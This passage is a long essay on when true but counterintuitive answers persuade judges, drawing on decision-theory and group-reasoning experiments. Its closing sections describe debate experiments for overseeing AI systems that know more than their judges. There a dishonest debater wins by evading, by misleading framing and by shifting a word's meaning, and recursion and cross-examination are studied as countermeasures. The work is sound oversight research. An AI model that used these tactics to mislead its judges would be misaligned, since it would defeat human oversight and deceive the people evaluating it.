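| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais thought that very prudent people would take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No set of utilities allows this. After removing what the two options have in common, the two preferences come to:

First choice: 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Second choice: 0.11 u(100) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

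These contradict each other. Savage's argument reaches the same conclusion without algebra. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take. Without that column of the table, the two choices are identical, so you should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

The argument on Allais's side is that the column matters because it changes what you are giving up. In the first choice you can be certain of a fortune, so it is reasonable to refuse even a 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing. In the second choice you will probably get nothing anyway, so you might as well accept slightly worse odds for a prize five times as large.

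Savage himself made Allais's choices when Allais presented them to him in Paris, but on reflection he changed them and concluded that he had made an error. Mongin argues that Allais intended his example as a claim about how a rational person may choose, and that later economists turned it into evidence about how people do choose. If Mongin is right, the number of people who make Allais's choices cannot settle the original dispute by itself, though what people choose after hearing the reasons is at least more relevant to it.

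In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to make the choices, showed them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate Savage's principle. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so on its own the result was suggestive at best.

### One experiment with two winners

Nearly fifty years later, researchers repeated the experiment online with real money, smaller prizes and 147 people recruited through the University of Osnabrück. The participants made the two key choices among others, then saw them again with an argument against their own answers. The 87 people who had followed Savage's principle read the case for Allais's choices, and the 60 who had violated it read Savage's case. Some of those 60 had made Allais's choices, and the others had done the reverse, taking the riskier option first and the safer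 one second.

The results depend on how one scores them.

| Score | For Savage | For Allais | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 86 people | 50 people | Savage |
| Conversion rate among those who read the argument | 32 of 60 (53%) | 31 of 87 (36%) | Savage |
| Moves between Savage's principle and Allais's choices | 16 people | 31 people | Allais |

The remaining 11 people ended with the reverse pattern.

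The differences in conversion rates and in moves were both statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but in opposite directions. A tester who chose the measure after seeing the data could have declared either man the winner.

Two things explain the disagreement. More people started on Savage's side, which tilts the net number of switches toward Allais. And half of the people whom Savage's argument converted had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody defended. Their conversions show that Savage's argument can beat an undefended choice, but are little evidence of whether it can beat Allais's argument.

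The fairest comparison would leave those people out. The published totals imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's choices. Of these, 16 switched after getting Savage's argument, a conversion rate of 38 to 48 percent, compared with 36 percent for Allais's argument. The rate for Savage's argument is still slightly higher, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance, so it seems best to call it a tie.

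The researchers concluded that Allais was correct and that violating the principle can be reasonable. Although 17 people kept to Allais's choices after reading the argument against them, the experiment does not seem to favour his argument over Savage's as clearly as that conclusion suggests.

The two arguments converted different shares of their readers. If people had switched merely to please whoever wrote the argument, those shares should have been about the same. In a separate experiment of the same kind, people were about as likely to switch when they read both arguments as when they read only the one against their choice. That is mildly reassuring for testers who can show people only one argument.

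Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result much more favourable to Savage by asking a different question. They described rules of choice in general terms and asked people which ones they wanted to follow. Eighty-three percent chose the sure-thing principle, but three-quarters of them then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34 percent of those who had broken the principle changed their choices to fit it, 16 percent gave it up, and the rest did neither.

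Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that most violations are mistakes. Their design has the advantage that the conflict is between two of a person's own judgments, so no outside expert has to supply an argument. But their participants never saw Allais's argument. A general rule can sound obvious until someone describes a situation in which it looks wrong, as Allais's argument does. The Osnabrück experiment included the opposing argument but stated each argument only in terms of one pair of choices. An experiment that combined the general rule with both arguments would be a better test than either.

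### A rejected truth or a disputed answer

When a standard answer doesn't persuade people, the test may have rejected a truth. The standard answer may also be wrong, or right only under assumptions that a sensible person could refuse.

The taxicab problem shows how hard it can be to tell. In a certain city, 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The standard answer is that the cab was Blue with probability 0.41:

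P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The plausible error is 80 percent, the witness's accuracy.

But the calculation uses the share of cabs in the city, while the question is about a cab in an accident. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to the standard answer on similar grounds. The problem gives no accident rates, so the standard answer assumes that the two companies' cabs are equally accident-prone. If Blue drivers have three times as many accidents per cab as Green drivers, the answer rises to about 68 percent. If the two companies have the same number of accidents overall, it is 80 percent, the answer usually counted as an error. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum also objected that a witness who knows that most cabs are Green may be less likely to call one Blue, so the accuracy measured in the court's test may not apply on the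 street.

The final tally does not separate judges by their reasons for rejecting 41 percent. A judge who rejects it after hearing these objections is not obviously making a mistake, but one who rejects it because "the witness is right 80 percent of the time" probably is.

Neither textbook theory nor ordinary people's intuitions can be right every time the two conflict, but mathematicians and psychologists have at different times sided with each. Cosmides and Tooby recall that until the early 1800s, when probability theory conflicted with the intuitions of "reasonable men", mathematicians concluded that the theory was wrong and changed it. By the 1970s, psychologists were treating the same kind of conflict as evidence that the intuitions were wrong.

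Stanovich and West fairly complained that people who defend the popular answer attack the standard rule when most people break it, but never when most people follow it, which suggests that the defenders start from the answer they want. Okasha replied that this misrepresents Levi, who did not reject the usual assumptions to make people look more rational. That reply seems right, though limited. The merit of an objection to the taxicab problem's assumptions doesn't depend on its motive or on how many people agree with its conclusion.

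The three main cases in this section probably deserve different treatment. In the disease problem, the doctor picks someone at random and all the relevant rates are given, so the 2 percent answer is hard to dispute. Anyone who doubts it could test a large group and count how many of those who test positive are ill. If judges still prefer 95 percent after hearing both sides, they have very likely rejected a truth. The taxicab answer depends on unstated assumptions, so the tester should fix the question before blaming the judges. The dispute between Savage and Allais is the hardest case because it is about what a person ought to want, which can't be settled by counting.

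A persuasion test alone cannot sort failures into these groups, because it records only which answer people accept. A sound argument that is hard to follow can get the same score as one with a doubtful premise. The tester also needs to know, for example, which step people rejected or how they respond when someone states the missing assumption.

Choosing better judges could provide that information. Mongin recommends experiments that record people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, identify the participants who reason well, and give special weight to the rules those people endorse. This is attractive for a case like Allais's, where nobody can check the answer in another way. But general ability may be a poor way to identify good judges, since the students with higher cognitive ability more often gave the answer to the AIDS problem that was wrong by a factor of almost fifty. A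 tester would do better to choose judges who can explain why the base rate matters, or to start with puzzles whose solutions anyone can check once they see them.

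## When the counterintuitive answer wins

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer surprises people, as the answer to the Monty Hall problem does, but anyone who can add can check it in a few seconds. On puzzles like this one, the argument for the truth persuades far more people than the argument for the plausible error.

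### What makes an answer demonstrable

An answer is demonstrable if someone who has it can prove it to the others with ideas they already accept, in the time available. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986), who studied groups solving mathematical problems, gave four conditions for this:

- The group shares a system of ideas, such as arithmetic or logic, in which the problem has a correct answer.
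- The group has enough information to reach that answer. One equation with two unknowns, for example, is not enough.
- The members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
- The member who has the solution also has the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as long as one member has it. Under "truth-supported wins", a lone correct member fails, and the group adopts the answer only if at least two members have it. If a share p of people can solve a problem alone and they form random groups of n, the predicted success rates are:

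Truth wins: 1 − (1 − p)^n

Truth-supported wins: 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

For example, if 22 percent of people can solve the problem alone, 63 percent of groups of four should succeed if one solver is enough to convince the group, but only 21 percent if it takes two.

### What a single argument can do

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar problems. After answering each problem, the student read one printed argument, supplied by earlier participants, for either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one. In Stanovich and West's experiments, the researchers wrote both sides themselves, and an expert may struggle to write a good case for an answer they know is wrong.

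Students who read the case for the truth after answering wrongly corrected 18 of 40 answers, while those who read the case for the error after answering correctly kept all 35 of theirs.

The researchers then tried a logic puzzle on people recruited online. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick. If she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her. But most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

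Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it, which excluded lucky guesses. In the main experiment, each person read one argument against their own answer. In one follow-up, the researchers drew the arguments at random, in case they had unwittingly picked stronger arguments for the right answer. In another, everyone read both the argument for the right answer and the argument for the wrong one.

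| Problem and arguments | Moved to the truth | Moved to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and similar, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 answers | 0 of 35 answers |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 people | 0 of 19 people |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument drawn at random | 41 of 83 people | 0 of 20 people |
| Paul and Linda, both arguments | 21 of 50 people | 0 of 5 people |

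The experiment in the last row is a both-sides persuasion test without rebuttals. The truth won on conversion rate, 42 percent to 0, and on net flow, by 21 people. But it narrowly lost the final verdict, because 26 of the 55 people ended with the right answer and 29 with the wrong one. A tester who looked only at the final verdict would have rejected a provable answer, even though everyone who changed their mind had switched to it.

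Five people are too few to show that the false argument is weak. But the three experiments with Paul and Linda included 44 people who began with the right answer, and none of them gave it up. If the false argument could persuade one such person in ten, the chance of all 44 keeping their answer would be only about 1 percent. These people had already solved the puzzle, though, so the result is little evidence of how the same argument would affect someone with no opinion.

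In the main experiment, 35 percent of the people who started with the wrong answer chose the highest of nine confidence levels, which meant they were as sure of it as they were of anything. Yet the more confident half changed their minds about as often (42 percent) as the less confident half (36 percent). Of the 65 people who changed their minds, 62 could then explain why the answer was yes. A control that reused the argument on a puzzle where its conclusion was false also suggests that they were following the logic.

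### Groups with one correct member

A person can respond when a listener gets stuck, which a written argument cannot do. Trouche and colleagues had Swiss students solve the Paul and Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22 percent of the students were right. After discussion, 14 of the 22 groups (64 percent) were right. Eleven groups had at least one correct member at the start, and all 11 adopted that member's answer. In five of them, a single person persuaded everyone else, even though the others had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

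The result almost exactly matches the 63 percent that "truth wins" predicts for groups of four, but this is partly luck, because the other three successful groups started with no correct member. The researchers also excluded one group that had a correct member but still answered "cannot be determined", arguing that widowed people might be neither married nor unmarried. Counting that group as a case where the correct answer lost would make the record 11 out of 12, although its objection to the question was reasonable, as with the taxicab problem.

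Of the 55 students whose groups reached the right answer, 31 then solved two new puzzles alone. One had the same structure as the original. The correct answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to answer "yes" would have got it wrong.

The best-known result comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70 to 80 percent of people solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10 to 20 percent working alone.

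That improvement is larger than one would expect even if a member who could solve the task always persuaded the rest of the group. With 10 to 20 percent of people able to solve it alone, between 41 and 67 percent of groups of five would include such a member. Some groups without one therefore probably worked out the answer together. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller improvement on the same task, from 9 to 50 percent.

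Confidence matters more in some other experiments. When Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs easy mathematical problems, the more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that such failures can happen because someone who alone has the right answer, but is unsure of it, may not speak up. A both-sides persuasion test removes this obstacle by assigning an advocate to each answer.

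### A correct sum that did not persuade

A correct answer can lose even when someone in the group speaks up for it. Trouche and colleagues repeated the group experiment with 10-year-olds in France, using three arithmetic problems. On two of them, the correct answer won in 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member. On the third, it won in only 8 of 13.

In one version of this third problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He pays €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. The natural answer is €10. Its advocate can say that he gained €10, lost €10 by buying back for €80 what he had sold for €70, and then gained €10 again.

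The children who got it right had good reasons, usually the sum above, but the researchers suggest that they could not explain what was wrong with the other calculation. The explanation is that the collector did not own the stamp when its price rose from €70 to €80, so he missed a gain but lost nothing. If a child can only repeat "160 minus 140", the listener still has two calculations that both look correct.

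The story seems to cause many of the wrong answers. In an earlier study of undergraduates by Sander and Mathieu (2005), the share giving the natural wrong answer fell from 46 to 12 percent when the collector traded two different objects instead of the same one twice. The arithmetic was identical, but the collector no longer seemed to take a loss in the middle. An honest advocate could therefore ask the judge to imagine two stamps.

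In the bat-and-ball problem, the check that proves the right answer also shows that the intuitive answer is wrong, because its prices don't add up to the stated total. In the stamp collector and Monty Hall problems, the advocate has to prove the right answer and separately show what is wrong with the intuitive one. A judge in the Monty Hall problem may follow the argument for 2/3 and still see nothing wrong with the argument for 1/2.

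### How far a surprising answer can spread

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether people who have just been persuaded can persuade others. They gave the bat-and-ball and Paul and Linda problems to 12 classes in Lyon, averaging 19 students each. Everyone first worked alone. Then six classes discussed the problems with whoever sat nearby, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence.

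Discussion spread the right answers quickly, even in a class where only 2 of 14 students started with one. Seeing neighbours' answers did not speed up improvement on either problem. In one of the classes that talked, nobody had the right answer at the start or end of the discussion.

The researchers also passed written arguments along four chains of people online, for eight generations. Each person read an argument for the right answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle and then wrote their own. The researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments by people who had started out wrong. By the end, the arguments were about as persuasive as at the beginning. Many writers had worked the argument out again in their own words rather than copying it. Even among the 26 people persuaded by an argument with steps missing, 18 wrote a complete one. But incomplete arguments persuaded only 22 percent of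 people, compared with 50 percent for complete ones.

Because the researchers chose which arguments to pass on, the chains do not show that the right answer would take over a population unaided. Claidière and colleagues addressed that with a simple model. In each generation, 10 percent of people find the right answer themselves. Everyone else hears N randomly chosen arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one is correct, it persuades them with probability T. Nobody abandons the right answer. If a share p of one generation has it, the share in the next is:

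0.1 + 0.9 × T × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With T at 50 percent, close to the rates in these experiments, the right answer settles at about 18 percent of the population if people hear one argument each, and at about 53 percent if they hear four. People may need to hear several arguments before a majority accepts a truth, even when no argument can make them abandon it afterward. A persuasion test with one short round may measure how well the truth does at the start of this process rather than at the end.

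Neither majority opinion nor authority could replace the argument. When the researchers told people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen a particular answer, nobody changed their mind, whichever answer it was. When people also read an argument for each answer, 62 percent of those who had been wrong accepted the truth if told that the majority favoured it, and 47 percent if told that the majority opposed it. This difference could have been due to chance.

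Authority did have some effect. When the experimenters told people the right answer without an argument, 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78 percent when the experimenters added the argument. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer without the argument could justify it, and none of them mentioned the experimenters as their reason. In a follow-up, only 4 of 28 people changed their minds after reading an argument, supposedly from a fellow participant, that the experimenters had said the answer was yes.

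### Confidently wrong, with nothing to check

These puzzles can all be solved from the information they contain. The psychologist Asher Koriat studied questions that most people answer wrongly and whose answers nobody can prove on the spot.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people are more confident in answers that more people give, whether or not those answers are correct. The common answer is usually right, so confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy. But on questions that most people get wrong, those who are wrong tend to be more confident than those who are right.

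In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat calculated how pairs would do if they always followed their more confident member. The pairs were hypothetical, since everyone had answered alone. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. On items that most people judged correctly, following the more confident member gave 86 percent correct answers, compared with 82 percent for the better member alone. On items that most people judged wrongly, it gave 20 percent, which was worse than either member alone (27 and 25 percent). Accuracy also fell on general-knowledge questions that most people got wrong, from 23 to 19 percent, but that drop could have been due to chance.

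These people never spoke to each other, so the results don't show whether a conversation would have helped. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), forty pairs of students answered true-or-false questions about geography, first separately and then together. One statement was that Lima, in Peru, is west of Miami, which is false but sounds true to people who picture South America directly below North America.

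On the seven questions that most people got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 34 percent when they answered alone to 21 percent after discussion. It recovered only to 26 percent when they later answered alone again. They were also more confident in their wrong joint answers than they had been separately. On the questions that most people got right, discussion raised accuracy from 79 to 89 percent.

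Deference to the more confident person explains only part of the decline. Koriat combined this experiment with a similar one on lines and found that, on items most people got wrong, pairs did worse than if they had always chosen the more confident member's answer. Faulty arguments for the wrong answers may have been convincing regardless of how confident the speaker was.

A both-sides persuasion test assigns someone to argue for the truth, but these pairs had no assigned advocate. Both students began with the same answer on about 64 percent of all the geography questions, so on the misleading ones there was often nobody to defend the right answer. An assigned advocate would have defended it, but without a map could only have offered a recollection against the other student's. The mental picture that misleads people would have supported the other student.

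### Why a true answer loses

The statement about Lima is no harder to understand than the bat-and-ball problem, and a single student with the right answer could have settled it with an atlas. So the failures seem to depend less on how surprising the truth is than on the resources available to the judges and advocates.

| Case | What is missing | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and Miami | Enough information | A map |
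| Unsure member who stays silent | Motivation to show the solution | An assigned advocate |
| Stamp collector | Ability to show why the rival answer is wrong | A better explanation, such as two stamps |
| Savage and Allais on gambles | A shared system of ideas | Perhaps nothing |

Trouche and colleagues also describe a case in which the judges could not have recognised the solution. Levin and Druyan (1993) found that discussion made schoolchildren worse at a physics problem. To solve it, the children had to distinguish how fast something moves from how fast it turns, which they had probably never learned to do. The wrong answer may even have reflected a better grasp of the physics they did know.

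The researchers explain Stanovich and West's results on base rates in much the same way. They say that experts have argued about those problems, and that untrained people can't be expected to discover Bayes' theorem during an experiment. This explanation fits the taxicab problem fairly well but is less convincing for the disease problem, where an advocate can avoid the theorem by counting people. The judges of that problem may have known enough to recognise a solution but never have seen one in a form they could follow.

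Explanations like these can be circular. If a truth wins, one can call it demonstrable, and if it loses, one can always find a condition that failed. The stamp problem illustrates this risk, since the researchers had chosen it as a problem with a provable answer and looked for an explanation only after the truth had lost five times. The conditions are useful only if they predict the result. Before the test, the tester could check whether the judges accept the premises, have the facts they need, and can follow a similar proof on an easier problem.

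Judges will need more than their own impressions to recognize questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. Koriat reports that people cannot pick out the questions most people get wrong, even when warned that some are included. On many important questions, judges will also be unable to follow the proof, because understanding the advocate's reasons takes years of training.

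## Experts and novices when the judge cannot follow the reasons

Two doctors recommend opposite treatments, and the patient has no time to study medicine. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, examines how a novice in this position can reasonably trust one expert more than the other. The novice either has no opinion on the subject or isn't confident enough in their own opinion to overrule either expert.

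When the truth is counterintuitive, most judges in a both-sides persuasion test start out with the wrong opinion and may not realise that the question calls for expertise.

### Reasons a novice can check, and signs of competence

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check it and esoteric if only an expert can. The bat-and-ball answer is demonstrable largely because every step of its proof is exoteric. When most of the premises are esoteric, the novice cannot tell whether they are true or how well they support the conclusion, and the other expert will usually dispute both.

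The novice can still look for signs that one expert is more competent. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman described a dispute in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every argument the other makes, while the other never offers one. A novice who can't assess the rebuttals can still notice that pattern. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were a much weaker sign of expertise, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

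Agreement from other experts counts only if they might have noticed a mistake. Suppose an expert would believe a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The expert's belief then multiplies the odds of the claim by 4. A second expert who also believes it multiplies the odds by a further factor:

P(second agrees | first believes it, claim true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, claim false)

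If the second expert is equally reliable and worked independently, this factor is also 4, and the two together multiply the odds by 16. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the factor is 1, and adding more such followers doesn't change the odds. The factor is also 1 for someone who agrees with the first expert 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true. People tend to overlook this. They are about as confident in a conclusion when several reports took it from one original source as when the reports relied on independent sources, even just after saying that independent sources are more believable.

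Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes check a statement later that they can't check now. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some way of knowing, without learning what it is.

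### What a skilled advocate of a falsehood can copy

Levy (2024) replied in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that these signs fail when novices most need them. In a long-running public dispute, such as that over climate change, the side that is wrong usually has skilled debaters and people with excellent credentials. It can accuse the majority of groupthink, and a novice would need to know the field well to judge whether experts in the majority defer to one another too much. Even a track record can be hard to assess. For example, a driver can tell that a mechanic's new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

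| Sign | Can a skilled advocate of a falsehood produce it? |
|---|---|
| Smooth rebuttals | Yes, with preparation |
| Credentials | Often, by recruiting someone who has them |
| Agreement from other experts | Partly, by finding allies and casting doubt on the majority's independence |
| No obvious bias | Often, by hiding an interest or accusing the other side of having one |
| Track record | With difficulty, if the judge saw the predictions before the outcomes |

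Levy concluded that people can use the signs only to extend trust they already have, so those who start by trusting the wrong sources will use the same signs and stay wrong. That seems right for disputes in which someone has worked to confuse the record, but it is probably too pessimistic when a tester can set the questions in advance and let the judge see how each one turns out.

A both-sides persuasion test removes most of these signs. If the same model argues for both answers, the two advocates have the same credentials and track record. The judge has only their arguments to go on, and a smooth rebuttal is the easiest sign to fake.

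### Trusting the adviser who agrees with you

Judges may also choose the wrong expert because they measure both against their own opinions. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues tested this in *The Expert and the Charlatan* with eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy on which academic economists largely agreed. British participants answered each question and saw the answers of two computerised advisers, who gave no reasons. In the main version, one adviser gave the economists' answer 85 percent of the time. The other always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of laypeople, which was right on six of the eleven questions. Participants knew how accurate each adviser was but not which was which, and they earned money by picking the better one.

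Participants overwhelmingly picked the less accurate adviser. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants exactly how that adviser chose its answers, but this hardly helped.

With that information, participants could have worked out which adviser to trust. The average participant got 47 percent of the questions right. Such a person agrees with the accurate adviser when both are right, or when both happen to pick the same one of three wrong answers:

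0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 / 3 ≈ 0.43

The popular answers, by contrast, matched an average of 63 percent of laypeople's choices. An ordinary participant should therefore have trusted the adviser who less often agreed with them. By the same formula, someone who expected to get about three-quarters of the questions right could reasonably have trusted the other adviser, so overconfidence also helps the worse adviser.

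The participants then went through the questions again, learning the correct answer after each one, and could switch advisers as they went. This gave them the kind of track record Goldman recommended, but they made poor use of it, and their choices improved only slowly and partially.

### Seeing that an expert is reliable, and hearing about it

People made better use of a track record in the experiments reported in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019). Participants judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, as in some of Koriat's studies. After each answer, they saw what one or more earlier participants had supposedly said, could change their own answer, and then learned who was right. By the tenth pair, they had good reason to trust the other answer. Depending on the group, it came from someone who had always been right, someone who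 had been right whenever confident, or a majority that had always been right.

Most people get the tenth pair wrong. In an American pilot study, 71 percent chose the wrong line at first. Of those, 82 percent switched to the answer of the person who had always been right, 80 percent to the majority's, and 58 percent to the confident person's.

The main experiment had 299 participants in the United States and 304 in Japan. Most of those who started out wrong on the tenth pair again deferred, except for Japanese participants who saw a confident expert. The researchers then asked everyone to write an argument that would persuade the next person. The obvious argument was that the source had been right nine times out of nine, or right whenever it was sure. But among those who had deferred, more than half mentioned the expert in only one of the six groups, the Americans who had followed a majority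 (57 percent). Some people (24 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Japan) argued from how the lines looked, although the other line had looked longer to them.

In a second experiment, 610 new participants judged the first nine pairs without help and then read a clear description of the expert's record. The description persuaded fewer people than seeing the record had. When the answer came from the expert who was always right or from the reliable majority, the odds that someone would accept it were 65 percent lower in the United States and 92 percent lower in Japan. If seeing the record persuaded 80 percent of people, for example, those drops in the odds would reduce that share to 58 percent in the United States and 24 percent in Japan.

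Some readers may have doubted that the description was honest, although the researchers had told them that its writer would earn a bonus if readers answered correctly. Either way, it is probably better for a tester to let the judge watch the expert get answers right, because an advocate may leave out the best checkable reason for believing a claim, and a judge who is only told that reason may discount it.

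One likely reason a track record worked so much better here than in the economics experiment is that people want to keep their opinions about trade and taxes but aren't attached to their opinions about a squiggle. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### The ice with an air bubble

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether judges who did not understand a subject could identify the truth from arguments alone. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people who stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

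They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. They wanted questions that the debaters understood well, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single insight could resolve, which ruled out anything like the bat-and-ball problem.

One question was about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

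The water level stays the same when floating ice with an air bubble inside it melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the bubble only makes the ice float higher. If the ice weighs 90 grams, it pushes aside 90 cubic centimetres of water. When it melts, it becomes 90 grams of water, which fills exactly that space.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. They had reason to doubt that ordinary debates would achieve this, because in earlier trials, smart and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate still did not reliably find the truth.

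The team based this judgement on trial and error. They had planned to compare judges' verdicts after a debate with their answers after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, but dropped the comparison to improve the format quickly. The trials therefore show that the false side could beat careful judges, but not how often it did or whether debate was better than one-sided argument.

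### How the false side won

The dishonest debater often avoided committing to a clear answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The other debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which points each side had answered, and the debaters tended to end up repeating their best lines.

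The dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this account did worse than those who got to build their own. The fallacious argument that the answer to the Monty Hall problem is one half is similar, since almost everything in it is true.

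The hardest tactic to deal with was a shift in what a word meant. Suppose the ice is floating in a full tub, and the dishonest debater argues:

*When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.*

Displacement is the amount of water that something pushes aside. If 80 cubic centimetres of ice and 10 of trapped air lie below the waterline, and the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 cubic centimetres of it are below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has increased from 80 to 90, but the total is still 90, so nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but its displacement stays at 90.

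| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 80 to 90 | No |
| The ice and the trapped air | No, it stays at 90 | Yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work. But if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice and the air. Explaining the trick takes more words than using it, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

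### Recursion and cross-examination

To stop the evasion, Barnes and colleagues introduced recursion, which narrows a debate to one small claim after another. In the iceberg debate it would go like this:

1. Both debaters argue at the same time, in at most 250 characters each. The dishonest one claims that the water spills over and gives a few supporting claims, including that the iceberg's displacement increases.
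2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument. The honest one might object that more displacement by the ice alone would not make the water spill.
3. The dishonest debater either concedes this objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenges it.
4. If they challenge it, the next round is only about whether the objection is right. The debaters give new arguments and objections about that narrower point.
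5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

Recursion spares the judge from weighing two long cases against each other, but it makes the ambiguity worse because each round takes a short phrase further from its context. The dishonest debater can wait to see which step the honest debater attacks before deciding what a phrase like "the iceberg" meant.

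Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim, before anyone had attacked it. Here the debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the trapped air.

- If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater quotes this and attacks the step from "displacement increases" to "the water spills over."
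- If the copy says that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air does not sink but escapes.
- If the copy dodges, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasive answer.

Debaters can ask an opponent the same question several times and quote whichever answer helps, which exposes inconsistent answers. This works for AI models because they can be copied, but people need a substitute. In one such substitute, a debater who suspects that the opponent has changed their meaning can return to the earlier round, make the opponent commit to an answer, and replay the debate from there. This depends on both players acting in good faith.

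Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, ordinary debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, roughly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

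### A video and no explanation

The team also tried a question about the surprising behaviour of a slinky, a loose toy spring. Videos showed beyond doubt what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid questions like this because they did not expect debate to work when the honest debater can only say that they have seen it happen.

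That was a sensible choice for people trying to improve a debate format, but it leaves out an important kind of truth. An advocate who could show the video would probably win at once, but one limited to words could only say "I have seen it" against an opponent's plausible physical theory, and might well lose. Vazsonyi was in much the same position with Erdős, since he had a simulation but no reason to offer. A tester who wants to avoid rejecting such truths should let advocates present observations as well as arguments, and let the judge check the observations.

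### A flaw that nobody can find

Recursion assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. While playing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther, Barnes found that this assumption can fail. The honest answer was that the pipes squirt equally far if no energy is lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

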